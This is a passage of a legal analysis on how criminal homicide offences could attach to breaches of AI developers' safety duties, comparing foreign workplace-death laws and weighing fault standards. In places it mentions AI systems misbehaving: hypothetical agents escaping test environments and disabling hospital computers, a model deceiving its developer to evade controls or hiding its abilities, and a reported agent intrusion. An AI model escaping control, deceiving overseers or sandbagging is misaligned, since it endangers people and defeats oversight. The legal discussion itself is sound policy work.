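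The new law places duties directly on the business owner or the "responsible managing officer", who either represents the business and has overall authority over it, or has corresponding responsibility for safety. According to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation of the *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021), the owner or officer must set up and run a safety management system with enough staff and money and, after an accident, make and carry out a plan to prevent another. They must also correct problems when the government orders it, and take the management measures needed to fulfil duties under other safety laws. These duties resemble SB 53's much more closely than a rule about blade guards does, because both laws require a company to organise itself for safety and leave most of the details to the company.

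If a violation results in a death, the officer faces at least one year in prison, a fine of up to 1 billion won, or both. The Act sets no maximum prison term, so the general limit of 30 years in Korean criminal law applies. The Act also does not specify a mental state, but Korea's Criminal Act generally excuses people who did not know the facts that made their conduct a crime, so the officer presumably must at least have known about the failing. The company can be fined up to 5 billion won unless it took due care in supervising the work.

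One chapter protects the public from defects in the design, manufacture or management of products, but "product" means manufactured or processed movable property. A robot would qualify, but a model that customers use over the internet probably would not.

Under the Korean Act, breach of the management duties is a crime only once there is a death, or several serious injuries or illnesses. A company could run for years without any safety system and commit no offence under the Act. This weakness matters more for AI than for factories. In *Grey*, the Court of Appeal considered what a prosecutor could have charged if nobody had died, and the Korean Act fails that check.

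Every Australian state and territory now has an offence of industrial manslaughter. Victoria's offence, in force since July 2020, is in section 39G of its Occupational Health and Safety Act 2004. It requires negligent conduct that breaches one of the Act's listed safety duties and causes the death of a person to whom the accused owed that duty. Conduct includes omissions, so the problem that *Lowe* creates in England does not arise. Some of the listed duties protect members of the public as well as workers, which avoids the Viareggio problem.

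Under Victoria's statute, conduct is negligent only if it falls greatly short of the care a reasonable person would have taken and involves a high risk of death, serious injury or serious illness. This is close to the English test for gross negligence, so requiring a breach of a safety duty mainly adds certainty about what the company should have been doing. Breaching most of these duties is also an offence in itself, so inspectors can prosecute before anyone dies. The statute exempts volunteers and ordinary employees but covers companies and their officers. An officer can be guilty even where the duty belonged to the company.

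Other Australian versions differ in ways a drafter might copy. In Queensland, conduct causes a death if it "substantially contributes" to it, which helps prosecutors when several failures combined, as they would in most AI accidents. Western Australia requires that the accused knew the conduct was likely to cause death or serious harm and went ahead regardless. Few AI executives would admit to knowing this, though the company's test results might provide evidence that they did.

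### Two American federal offences

Congress passed the first version of the offence now in 18 U.S.C. 1115 in 1838, in response to frequent boiler explosions on steamboats. It is sometimes called seaman's manslaughter, but it also covers people who are not seamen. The text in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Misconduct or neglect of ship officers* (2010) applies a different test to each group. Captains, engineers and other crew are guilty if someone dies through their misconduct, negligence or inattention to their duties on the vessel. Owners, charterers and inspectors are guilty if someone dies through their fraud, neglect or violation of law, among other faults. If the owner is a corporation, an executive who controls the ship's operation is guilty only if he or she "knowingly and willfully" caused or allowed the wrongdoing. All of them face up to ten years in prison.

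A federal appeals court held in *United States v O'Keefe* (2005) that ordinary negligence, rather than gross negligence, is enough for the offence, although the U.S. Department of Justice's *General Maritime Offenses*, an archived manual for prosecutors, describes it as one of criminal negligence. In *Seaman's Manslaughter*, Hilder and Creech (2019), two defence lawyers, call the offence "the criminalization of death by negligence" and describe a resurgence in its use. Prosecutions remain few. TRAC, which compiles federal court records, counts eight in the 2026 fiscal year.

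The ship offence makes it easiest to convict the people nearest to the accident. Under an AI law that copied it, an engineer could be convicted for a moment's inattention, but an executive only with proof of knowledge. This makes some sense on a ship, where the captain is in command, but at an AI company people far above the engineers make the important decisions about testing and release. The offence also covers inspectors, and this is more worth copying, since an AI version could cover an outside auditor who passes a model without examining it.

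The federal workplace offence, 29 U.S.C. 666(e), is at the other extreme. It requires a wilful breach and carries a maximum of six months in prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Willful Violation Of A Safety Standard Which Causes Death To An Employee*, prosecutors must prove that an employer in a business affecting commerce wilfully violated a safety standard, rule, order or regulation, and that the violation caused an employee's death. A violation is wilful if the employer intentionally disregards the standard or is plainly indifferent to it. Prosecutors need not prove intent to harm. An employer's belief that the forbidden practice was safe is not a defence, and replacing the official standard with its own judgement may itself be evidence of intentional disregard. Applied to AI, this rule would cover a developer that skips a required test because its engineers sincerely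 consider the test useless.

The offence covers only breaches of specific rules. Under the statute, reproduced on the *Penalties* page of OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, employers can owe civil penalties for breaching section 5, which includes a general duty to protect workers from recognised deadly hazards. But the subsection on deaths omits section 5. An employer who wilfully ignores an obvious hazard and causes a worker's death can therefore escape this offence if the agency never wrote a standard for that hazard. Standards for AI would often be missing because the field changes so fast.

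The same statute punishes anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in a required safety record. The maximum prison term is six months, the same as for a wilful violation that kills someone, and the statute sets no higher penalty if the lie leads to a death. A later sentencing law raised the maximum fines for the death offence to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, as the lawyers Schwartz and Conn explain.

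### The six offences side by side

| Offence | Duty breached | Fault | Causal wording | Possible defendants | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Criminal Code, articles 43 and 589 | Rules for preventing workplace accidents | Negligence, which may consist of the breach itself | Negligently "causes" a death | Any individual; the company under a separate decree | 7 years, or 15 for several victims; about €1.5 million for a company |
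| France, Penal Code, article 221-6 | Any duty of care or safety in statute or regulation; a particular duty for the higher tier | Negligence; manifestly deliberate breach for the higher tier | "Causing" a death, with more fault required of individuals who caused it indirectly | Individuals and companies | 3 years, or 5 in the higher tier; €375,000 for a company, plus bans and closure |
| South Korea, Serious Accidents Punishment Act | Duties to organise and manage safety | None stated for the officer; the company escapes if it supervised with care | Violation "resulting in" a fatal accident | Owners, responsible managing officers and companies | 30 years under the general limit; 5 billion won for a company |
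| Australia (Victoria), section 39G | Listed duties to workers and the public | Negligence that falls greatly short of reasonable care and involves a high risk | Conduct that "causes the death" | Companies, other duty-holders and officers, but not ordinary employees | 25 years; about A$20 million for a company |
| United States, 18 U.S.C. 1115 | Duties aboard ship; for owners and inspectors, any relevant law | Ordinary negligence for crew; knowledge and wilfulness for executives | Negligence or violation by or through which a life "is destroyed" | Crew, owners, charterers, inspectors and executives | 10 years |
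| United States, 29 U.S.C. 666(e) | A specific workplace standard, rule, order or regulation | Wilfulness | Violation that "caused death to any employee" | Employers, including some company officers | 6 months, or 1 year for a repeat offence; $500,000 for a company |

The penalties do not rise with the degree of fault. An American employer whose wilful safety breach kills a worker faces up to six months in prison, while a ship's engineer whose inattention causes a death faces up to ten years. The difference probably owes more to history than to principle, and drafters should not treat either figure as a guide to what an AI offence deserves.

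The causal wording varies much less. All six offences require the breach or the negligence to have caused the death. This requirement is reasonable when the breach is a missing machine guard, because a court can ask whether a guard would have stopped the blade, but it works badly when the breach is a failure to file a report.

### How the UK links a withheld report to a death

Under the Automated Vehicles Act, a company that wants its cars to drive themselves on British roads must obtain authorisation and take responsibility for how they drive. Regulators depend heavily on what the company tells them. Simon Lightwood, a transport minister, said the company and its senior managers were under a "duty of candour", according to the trade publication TaxiPoint. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024 but left ministers to choose when these provisions would take effect.

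The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses a two-tier offence, with the basic offence in section 24. A company commits it by giving the Secretary of State false or misleading information relevant to safety, or by failing to provide such information when required. Information is relevant if it would affect a reasonable observer's assessment of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The company has a due-diligence defence if it can prove that it took all reasonable precautions. Anyone, including a junior engineer, also commits the offence by destroying, altering or suppressing required information to keep the truth from the government, and the due-diligence defence doesn't apply to them. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

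Section 25 applies when the basic offence is followed by a death or serious injury, and it carries a maximum sentence of 14 years. Suppose a company's cars repeatedly fail to notice cyclists at dusk. The company has to report these failures but leaves most of them out. Six months later, one of its cars kills a cyclist while driving itself at dusk. The prosecution must first prove the basic offence, which here is the misleading report. It must then prove that accurate information would have made a reasonable person see a greater risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident than the actual report did. Finally, it must prove that a car using the same automated feature was in an incident of that kind, and that someone died or was seriously injured as a result.

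The prosecution does not have to prove that an honest report would have prevented the crash. Under ordinary but-for causation, it would have to prove that an official would have read the report in time, taken it seriously and ordered a change, and that the change would have saved the cyclist. If each of those four steps was 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be only 41 per cent, and no jury could be sure that the report would have saved the cyclist. Prosecutors would fail in nearly every case of this kind, including the worst.

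The Act replaces this chain with a requirement that the accident match the hidden risk. If the same car had hit a parked van because its brakes failed, the hidden reports about cyclists would not support the higher offence. Italian law similarly requires the broken rule to be one that guards against the kind of harm that occurred, but that requirement limits ordinary causation, while the British one largely replaces it.

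Causation remains only as a defence. The accused can escape the higher offence by proving that, by the time of the incident, the breach had "no significant continuing effect" on the risk that the incident would occur. A company could do this by showing that it had corrected the software, or that the government had learned of the problem from someone else and dealt with it. Showing that officials would have ignored an honest report would be much harder, because the company would need evidence about a decision they never had the chance to make.

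Shifting this burden is the most questionable part of the design. A company may be convicted over a death that an honest report would not have prevented, because it cannot prove this. Its fault may also have been slight, since the basic offence does not require an intention to deceive and the company must prove its own diligence. Fourteen years is a long sentence for someone in that position. The best argument for the rule is that the company created the uncertainty by withholding the information and should not benefit from it. This argument is convincing when the company lied, but less so when a badly run department missed a deadline.

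The Act uses ordinary causal wording for another offence, using an automated vehicle in a dangerous state, which has a higher tier where that use "causes the death of another person". That wording is enough there because the danger is physical. The contrast suggests that Parliament deliberately chose the weaker link in section 25 because it is hard to prove that a reporting failure caused a death.

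Sections 26 and 27 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deal with the liability of senior managers and of an individual nominated by the company. Before the Act passed, Giannini and Kwik criticised the British proposals, along with French and Singaporean models, for overlooking that an AI producer is not monolithic. Nominating someone in advance at least saves investigators some of the work of finding the person who knew.

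### Adapting the two kinds of offence to AI

Section 25 could be applied to AI incident reports fairly directly, but the "particular kind" of incident would need a more careful definition. A car can go wrong in a limited number of ways, whereas a general-purpose model can contribute to a poisoning, a cyberattack or a fraud. If the statute defined the kinds broadly, so that every cyberattack counted as the same kind, a company that hid a report about one minor flaw could be liable for almost any later attack. If it defined them too narrowly, no two incidents would match. SB 53's categories of catastrophic risk are a possible starting point. If a developer concealed tests in which its agents escaped their test environment, and an agent later escaped and shut down a hospital's computers, killing a patient, that death would match the concealed risk. A death from a poison that the same model helped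 a user make would not.

The statute would also have to specify which system must be involved in the death. Under the British offence, the car in the accident must have been using the automated feature that the missing information was about. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a flaw concealed in one model may survive in the next. If the statute covered only the original model, a company could escape liability by changing the version number, so it should also cover later models that share the flaw.

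A further problem is that the defence assumes someone would have acted on the report. British ministers can suspend a car's authorisation, but the California office that receives incident reports has no power under SB 53 to withdraw a model. A developer there could plausibly argue that a punctual report would have changed nothing. A legislature that wants to punish missing reports as severely as Britain does should first make sure that the recipient can act on them.

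Even with these changes, the offence could only cover deaths that follow the breach. A company that reports a fatal incident on the sixteenth day, for example, did not cause that incident by reporting late. The higher penalty would apply only if another incident of the same kind followed before the effect of the delay had passed.

For control duties, Victoria's offence is the best of these models. It covers omissions and deaths among the public, specifies which duties it applies to, and requires proof that the breach caused the death. Whether a missing safeguard caused a death is at least a sensible question to ask. A drafter could add the French higher tier for companies that deliberately break a specific rule. For information duties, section 25 of the British Act is the better model, because prosecutors could seldom prove that a missing report would have saved a life.

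## Choosing which AI safety duties can support the offence

Victoria's offence of industrial manslaughter builds on a list of workplace duties that employers already knew. AI developers' duties are much newer, and the legislatures that created them mostly wanted companies to disclose information rather than make specific changes to their models. A drafter has to decide which breaches of these duties are clear and dangerous enough to support a homicide charge.

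### What developers must do now

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer's safety framework to cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow from them, and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It also must not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

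The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In March 2026 the governor signed an amendment that replaced it with a less strict law, close to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, whereas California's law requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also make rules.

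Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) largely copies California's duties and adds an annual independent audit.

The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market. Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires providers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable.

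| Law | In force | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
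| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 10 days for a death | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these penalties is criminal. The state penalties are also much lower than legislators first planned. California's maximum was originally $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York reduced its maximums from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. All three states also require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but the penalties apply only to large developers.

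European fines could be far heavier, up to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. But according to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The American penalty provisions have no general fault requirement.

States have had little time to enforce their AI safety laws. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, and the most prominent allegation under California's law, about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, depended on the wording of a safety framework. Meanwhile, state attorneys general have used older laws. In August 2026 Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under its consumer-protection laws, and 15 states had already demanded records from the company, as Slabe reports.

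Congress could still replace the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in 2026, which would require transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits nationwide, but it had not become law by late August. President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation in December 2025, days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, and states have continued to regulate AI. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argued in July that the three laws already amount to a national framework.

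A drafter should still plan for federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. By its terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress displaced its duties, prosecutors could no longer base a state homicide charge on a breach of them. California has partly addressed this problem for incident reports. The state may designate an equivalent federal standard, and a company that opts into that standard breaks California law if it fails to meet it. A homicide statute could likewise cover a breach of either the state duty or its federal equivalent, but this would not help if Congress barred state penalties altogether.

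### Precise duties and useful duties

A company must be able to tell in advance what a criminal law forbids. For a breach of duty to support a homicide charge, the legislature should also have created the duty to prevent deaths, and complying with it must be able to change the outcome. Otherwise the breach is as irrelevant to the death as a driver's lapsed licence is to a fatal skid on an icy street. Current AI laws meet these requirements unevenly, because most of the duties that could save lives are vague and the most precise duties seldom save lives.

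Information duties are usually the precise ones. For example, a transparency report must state the model's release date and the languages it supports, and anyone can check whether it does. But omitting a language from the list will not cause a death. Even the summaries of risk assessments protect people only if a reader notices a problem and has some power over the release. California allows the company to publish them on the day it releases the model, when it is too late for anyone to object.

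Incident reporting is more closely connected to the danger, but most reports come after someone has been hurt. Under the three state laws, stolen weights or a loss of control count as a critical safety incident only if they cause death or injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls. This counts without an injury if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The legislatures chose this narrow definition. California's legislative analysis records that amendments limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the original New York definition, which included critical failures of a company's controls if they suggested that the model could cause critical harm. Under that definition, the state might have received reports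 before the first death.

The 24-hour warning seems the information duty most likely to save a life, because it goes to the police or another public authority that can act at once. Suppose a developer's model escapes, disrupts one hospital's computers and injures a patient. The company sees that the model is spreading to other hospitals but warns no one, and three days later a patient dies in one of them. The duty was precise and meant to prevent deaths, and a warning might have given that hospital time to disconnect its systems.

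However, the duty has a serious gap, because it applies only if the event is already a critical safety incident. A developer that finds its escaped model inside a hospital's network before anyone is hurt may not have to warn anyone if the model has not deceived the developer. According to a Lawfare analysis that Slabe cites, arguably none of the state laws required a report even of the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents. A drafter who wants to use this duty should first extend it to any event that the developer knows poses an imminent risk of death.

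Europe's deadlines cover more events. A company that has signed the Code has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt. It must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. However, Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* says the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear. That uncertainty is tolerable in a voluntary code, but it would make the reporting duty a poor basis for a homicide charge.

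Control duties could prevent more deaths, but the laws state them in very general terms. Article 55 requires a company to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", and an engineer cannot tell from that whether a particular release is legal. Under the Code, a company promises to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but it sets its own criteria for acceptability. New York's original ban on releases that create an unreasonable risk was at least binding, and it left a court to decide which risks were unreasonable.

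Constructive manslaughter is only useful if the underlying breach is easier to prove than negligence. Criminal courts can apply a standard such as "unreasonable", but proving that breach means proving most of negligent homicide, so it adds little to the case, as in Canada and Victoria. A breach of a rule such as "do not release a model above this capability threshold without this safeguard" would be easier to prove, but none of the four laws contains such a rule.

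Testing is hard to classify, because testing alone does not make a model safer. A company could run every test, ignore the results and release the model anyway. A duty to test becomes a control duty when the law forbids release until the company has finished the test and applied the safeguards that the result requires. A drafter should use this combined form, because a bare duty to test would extend the offence to a company whose omitted test would have found nothing.

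The purpose of these duties raises a less obvious problem. All three state laws target disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. Suppose a company omits a safeguard against chemical weapons, and a user then makes a nerve agent with the model's help and kills one neighbour. The company could argue that the safeguard existed only to prevent mass casualties. This argument seems weak, since a rule meant to stop a dam from flooding a town surely also protects the one farmer who drowns. The statute could still rule it out by providing that one death of the relevant kind is enough. The laws also exclude risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. A homicide offence should keep that exclusion, because withholding information the user could have found elsewhere would have made little difference.

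Securing model weights is a better-defined control duty than most, because a company can specify who has access, what equipment holds the weights and how it checks for intruders. The duty exists to prevent theft and misuse, which weakens the objection that a thief, not the developer, did the killing. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if they did not take adequate security measures. That liability is civil, so it does not settle whether a manslaughter conviction would be fair.

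### When the company writes its own rule

Most of the control duties in the American laws are in the companies' own safety frameworks, where a company may promise to run a particular test or withhold a dangerous model. The company therefore writes the rules it could be punished for breaking. If a breach could also support a homicide charge, every specific promise would become a legal risk.

One company might promise an outside test for biological risks before every major release, while its competitor promises only "appropriate evaluation". If both skip the outside test and both models help someone to kill, the first company has clearly broken its framework, but the second can argue that its internal checks were appropriate. Only the first is likely to be convicted, even though both took the same risk. It will presumably remove the promise from its next framework, and other companies will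 do the same.

OpenAI and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, disagreed over this kind of wording in February 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it had treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity under its framework. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without them. According to Fortune's report that month, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue goals for long periods without supervision. OpenAI's tests suggested that the model lacked this ability, though the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.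 It told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law. The California Attorney General's office would not comment on whether it was investigating, and the allegation remained unresolved.

Nobody claimed that GPT-5.3-Codex had killed anyone. If it had, and if breach of the framework could support a homicide charge, OpenAI's argument might well have succeeded even if the Midas Project had the better reading. American courts generally resolve genuine doubt about the meaning of a criminal law in favour of the accused. A court that applied this principle to a framework would reward the company for its own unclear drafting. Contract law, by contrast, often reads an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. A regulator could reasonably adopt the contract rule when it imposes a fine, but a court should not use it to convict someone of homicide.

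### Making the promises firmer

The simplest remedy is for the law to set minimum content. New York's requirement to describe procedures "in detail" is a small step, but a detailed description of a weak procedure still satisfies it. The EU Code goes further by generally requiring companies to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, include at least one tier that the model has not reached, and describe in general terms the safeguards for each tier. A criminal law would need to name the safeguards, at least for the most dangerous capabilities. Any such list would quickly become outdated, so it probably belongs in regulations that an agency can revise. New York's office has a general power to make rules to implement its Act, but the additional requirements the Act specifically mentions are for reporting and publication, so a court might not let the office prescribe safeguards.

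Some lawyers would instead fill the gaps with a general standard of care. Kierans and colleagues argue that American negligence law already gives voluntary standards some legal force, because courts ask what was reasonable and not merely what was customary. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugboats did not have one. A general standard is a good answer to an industry whose promises are all vague, but it belongs in a damages claim. If it were the underlying breach for manslaughter, prosecutors would be back to proving negligence.

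A regulator could also approve each framework before it takes effect. Approval would make a private promise much more like a public rule, and might satisfy a French court that insisted on a particular duty imposed by the state. It could also have settled the meaning of OpenAI's safeguard clause before the release. None of the four laws requires approval, although the European AI Office receives an unredacted copy of each signatory's framework within five business days of the company confirming it.

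A regulator needs staff who understand the models to approve safety plans. The chairs who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. An understaffed regulator may approve mediocre plans, and after a death the company will cite the approval in its defence. Kierans and colleagues propose certification by a federal body, but they also warn that in Japan before the Fukushima disaster, formal compliance procedures hid critical safety problems. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, separate from SB 315, poses a related danger. It would protect a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and met other conditions. A vague protocol would be hard to breach and would still protect the company.

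Illinois relies on audits. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, and must describe any material departures from the statutory duties, including the duty to follow the framework. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from companies' own reports to independent verification. Audits would also help prosecutors, because once an auditor has told the board that the company is skipping a safeguard, the board could hardly claim that it did not know.

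However, audits cannot make up for a weak framework. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the statute and its own framework, and a company that promises almost nothing can easily comply with its framework. Audits may even give companies another reason to keep their promises vague, so frameworks need minimum required content. Audits are also annual, while developers release models every few months, so a new model could cause a death before the next audit.

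The law should also limit when a company can weaken its framework. California gives companies 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. As written, this means a company could drop a difficult safeguard on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the change at the end of the month. The ban on misleading statements might catch a company that still had its old promises on its website, but that addresses the problem only indirectly. The EU Code requires each update to carry a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why, so a prosecutor can at least tell which rules applied.

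Companies should be able to replace tests that turn out to be useless, so the law should not ban all weakening of a safety framework. It should instead fix the framework for each model when that model's final safety testing begins. Any later relaxation would apply only to the next model, unless the regulator agreed to an exception. This would stop a company that disliked a test result from rewriting the threshold before release.

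Even with these remedies, prosecutors should not be able to base a homicide charge on just any broken promise in a framework. The charge should rest on a breach of minimum safeguards set by the state, or of safeguards that a regulator has approved as binding for this purpose. Breaking a promise that goes further should lead only to a fine. This would weaken deterrence somewhat, but companies would have less reason to stop making ambitious promises.

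### A shortlist

Releasing a model without a safeguard that the law requires at its level of capability is the strongest basis for a homicide charge. Releasing it before completing a required test should also count, provided the law makes the test a condition of release. Both rules should cover extensive use inside the company, because a model can escape before any customer has access to it. Failing to meet a specified security standard for model weights should count too. All of these breach control duties, so the ordinary requirement that the breach caused the death can apply, as it does in Victoria.

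Two breaches of information duties are also serious enough to support the offence. One is failing to give the 24-hour warning of an imminent risk of death, once that duty covers events in which nobody has yet been hurt. The other is knowingly hiding a continuing danger by lying about it or suppressing a required incident report. For both, the statute should use the link in section 25 of the British Automated Vehicles Act and require that the death match the danger the company failed to disclose. The existing bans on false statements are a good starting point because they already exclude honest and reasonable mistakes.

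Other reporting and publishing failures should lead only to fines. They include missing or incomplete frameworks and transparency reports, late registrations, late internal-risk summaries, and incident reports that miss the 15-day or 72-hour deadline without concealing a continuing danger. Failing to hire an auditor should also lead only to a fine. Slabe would allow strict liability for missed deadlines and for releases without a required audit, which is reasonable when the penalty is modest. Retaliation against a whistleblower should carry its own penalty and entitle the employee to a remedy. It should support a homicide charge only if the company used it to hide a danger that later killed someone.

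If California added a homicide offence to SB 53, only the two information duties would be nearly ready to support it. The legislature would first have to write the control duties. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) also describes the law as a limited regime and questions whether disclosure is enough to address catastrophic risk.

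## Deciding how much fault to require

Suppose California adds one of the missing control duties to its law, barring developers from releasing a model that can break into computer networks until they have tested the safeguard meant to prevent this. A company releases such a model without the test. The safeguard does not work, an AI agent running on the model breaks into a hospital's computers and shuts them down, and a patient dies. Assume that the test would have exposed the flaw and that the company would then have fixed it, so nobody disputes causation.

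Whether the company deserves a homicide conviction still depends on why it missed the test. An outside laboratory may have forged the results well enough to fool a careful client. Perhaps nobody at the company noticed that the test had never been run. Or the chief executive may have known that it hadn't been run and released the model anyway to beat a competitor, sincerely believing that the model was safe.

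### One missed test at six levels of fault

Under strict liability, the prosecution proves the release, the missing test and the death, and the company is guilty even if a laboratory deceived it. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, proposes strict-liability offences for AI developers, covering public harm and systemic risks. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post prompted by the attack on Hugging Face, would treat whatever an AI does as an act of the company that deployed it. One reader of the post gave a good reason to ignore fault, which is that negligence rules can discourage companies from gathering evidence that their models are dangerous. Another replied that the owner of a dog that bites someone should pay the medical bills, but that it would be "frankly deranged" to treat the owner as the biter. A drafter can address the worry about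 evidence by judging the company on what it should have found out, without convicting a company that was deceived by a forgery.

If the law allows a due-diligence defence, the deceived company could probably prove it took care by producing its contract with the laboratory and its records of checking the work. If the test is negligence, the prosecution must prove that the company did not take care, so a company with poor records benefits from any doubt about what it did.

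Negligence also depends on what the company should have foreseen. Giannini and Kwik distinguish foresight of the specific way an accident happened from foresight of a general risk of harm. Nobody could have predicted that an agent would enter this hospital on this day, but the rule was made to reduce the risk of agents breaking into networks. An AI statute should specify that foresight of the general risk is enough, because otherwise the unpredictability of AI would excuse nearly everyone.

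Gross negligence requires much worse conduct. English juries currently decide whether the breach was bad enough to need a criminal sanction, a test that critics call circular. The Law Commission would instead have them ask whether the conduct was "truly exceptionally bad" and fell far below what could reasonably be expected. A well-run company that overlooked a single test would not meet that standard, but a company that had no system for checking tests might. Prosecutors must also prove that there was a serious and obvious risk of death, which may be hard when the company has never tested the model.

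If the offence requires a knowing breach, it covers a company whose chief executive knew of the breach but not one that failed to notice it. Recklessness as to death is harder to prove against that executive. Under the Law Commission's proposal for reckless manslaughter, his guilt would depend mainly on what he believed about the danger. He would be reckless if his engineers told him that the model could kill someone and he believed them, but not if he really thought it was harmless.

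An executive who considers the danger and decides that nothing will go wrong is harder to classify. American law might call him reckless, because he was aware of the risk. Most continental systems recognise only intention and negligence. As Giannini and Kwik explain, courts there may find that someone who accepts a possible death intended it, but that someone who unreasonably dismisses the possibility was only negligent. A drafter who borrows a term from another country should therefore define it.

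| Fault required | A laboratory forged the results | Nobody noticed | The chief executive knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Strict liability with a due-diligence defence | Not guilty if the company proves its care | Guilty | Guilty |
| Negligence | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Gross negligence | Not guilty | Guilty only if the failure was extreme | Probably guilty if the risk of death was obvious |
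| Knowing breach | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Recklessness as to death | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty unless he recognised the risk |

These levels of fault cannot be strictly ranked, because knowing breach concerns the rule, whereas gross negligence and recklessness concern the danger. A chaotic company can be grossly negligent without knowing it has broken a rule. An executive who skips a required test that every expert considers worthless knowingly breaks the rule, but he may not be careless about anyone's life.

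The offence is mainly meant for a chief executive who deliberately broke a safety rule but did not intend the resulting death and may not have foreseen it. Criminal lawyers have argued for decades about whether a deliberate lesser wrong is enough to make someone guilty of causing a death.

### The argument over constructive liability

The English criminal lawyer Andrew Ashworth defends what he calls the correspondence principle, under which the accused must be at fault for every part of the crime, including its result. If the crime consists of causing a death, being at fault for some smaller harm is not enough. On this view, a chief executive whose untested model causes a death should be convicted only of releasing it without testing, because a competitor who skipped the same test may have avoided causing a death only by luck.

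Gardner, in *Rationality and the Rule of Law in Offences Against the Person*, replies that English law has never contained this principle. The traditional rule is only that there is no guilty act without a guilty mind, and a constructive offence satisfies it when the lesser crime requires one. Gardner's example is assault occasioning actual bodily harm. A person who commits an assault takes the risk that it will injure someone and that he will then be guilty of a worse crime. In Gardner's terms, committing the assault changes his "normative position", so that consequences which would not otherwise have counted against him now do.

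Jeremy Horder developed the same idea in a 1995 article criticising Ashworth's principle. On his view, someone who deliberately wrongs another person can no longer dismiss the resulting harm to that person as bad luck, even if nobody could have foreseen it. This is a more careful version of Raymond of Penyafort's answer to the robber. Horder's view explains why we feel differently about a man who throws a punch that happens to kill and a man who trips over a kerb and kills someone.

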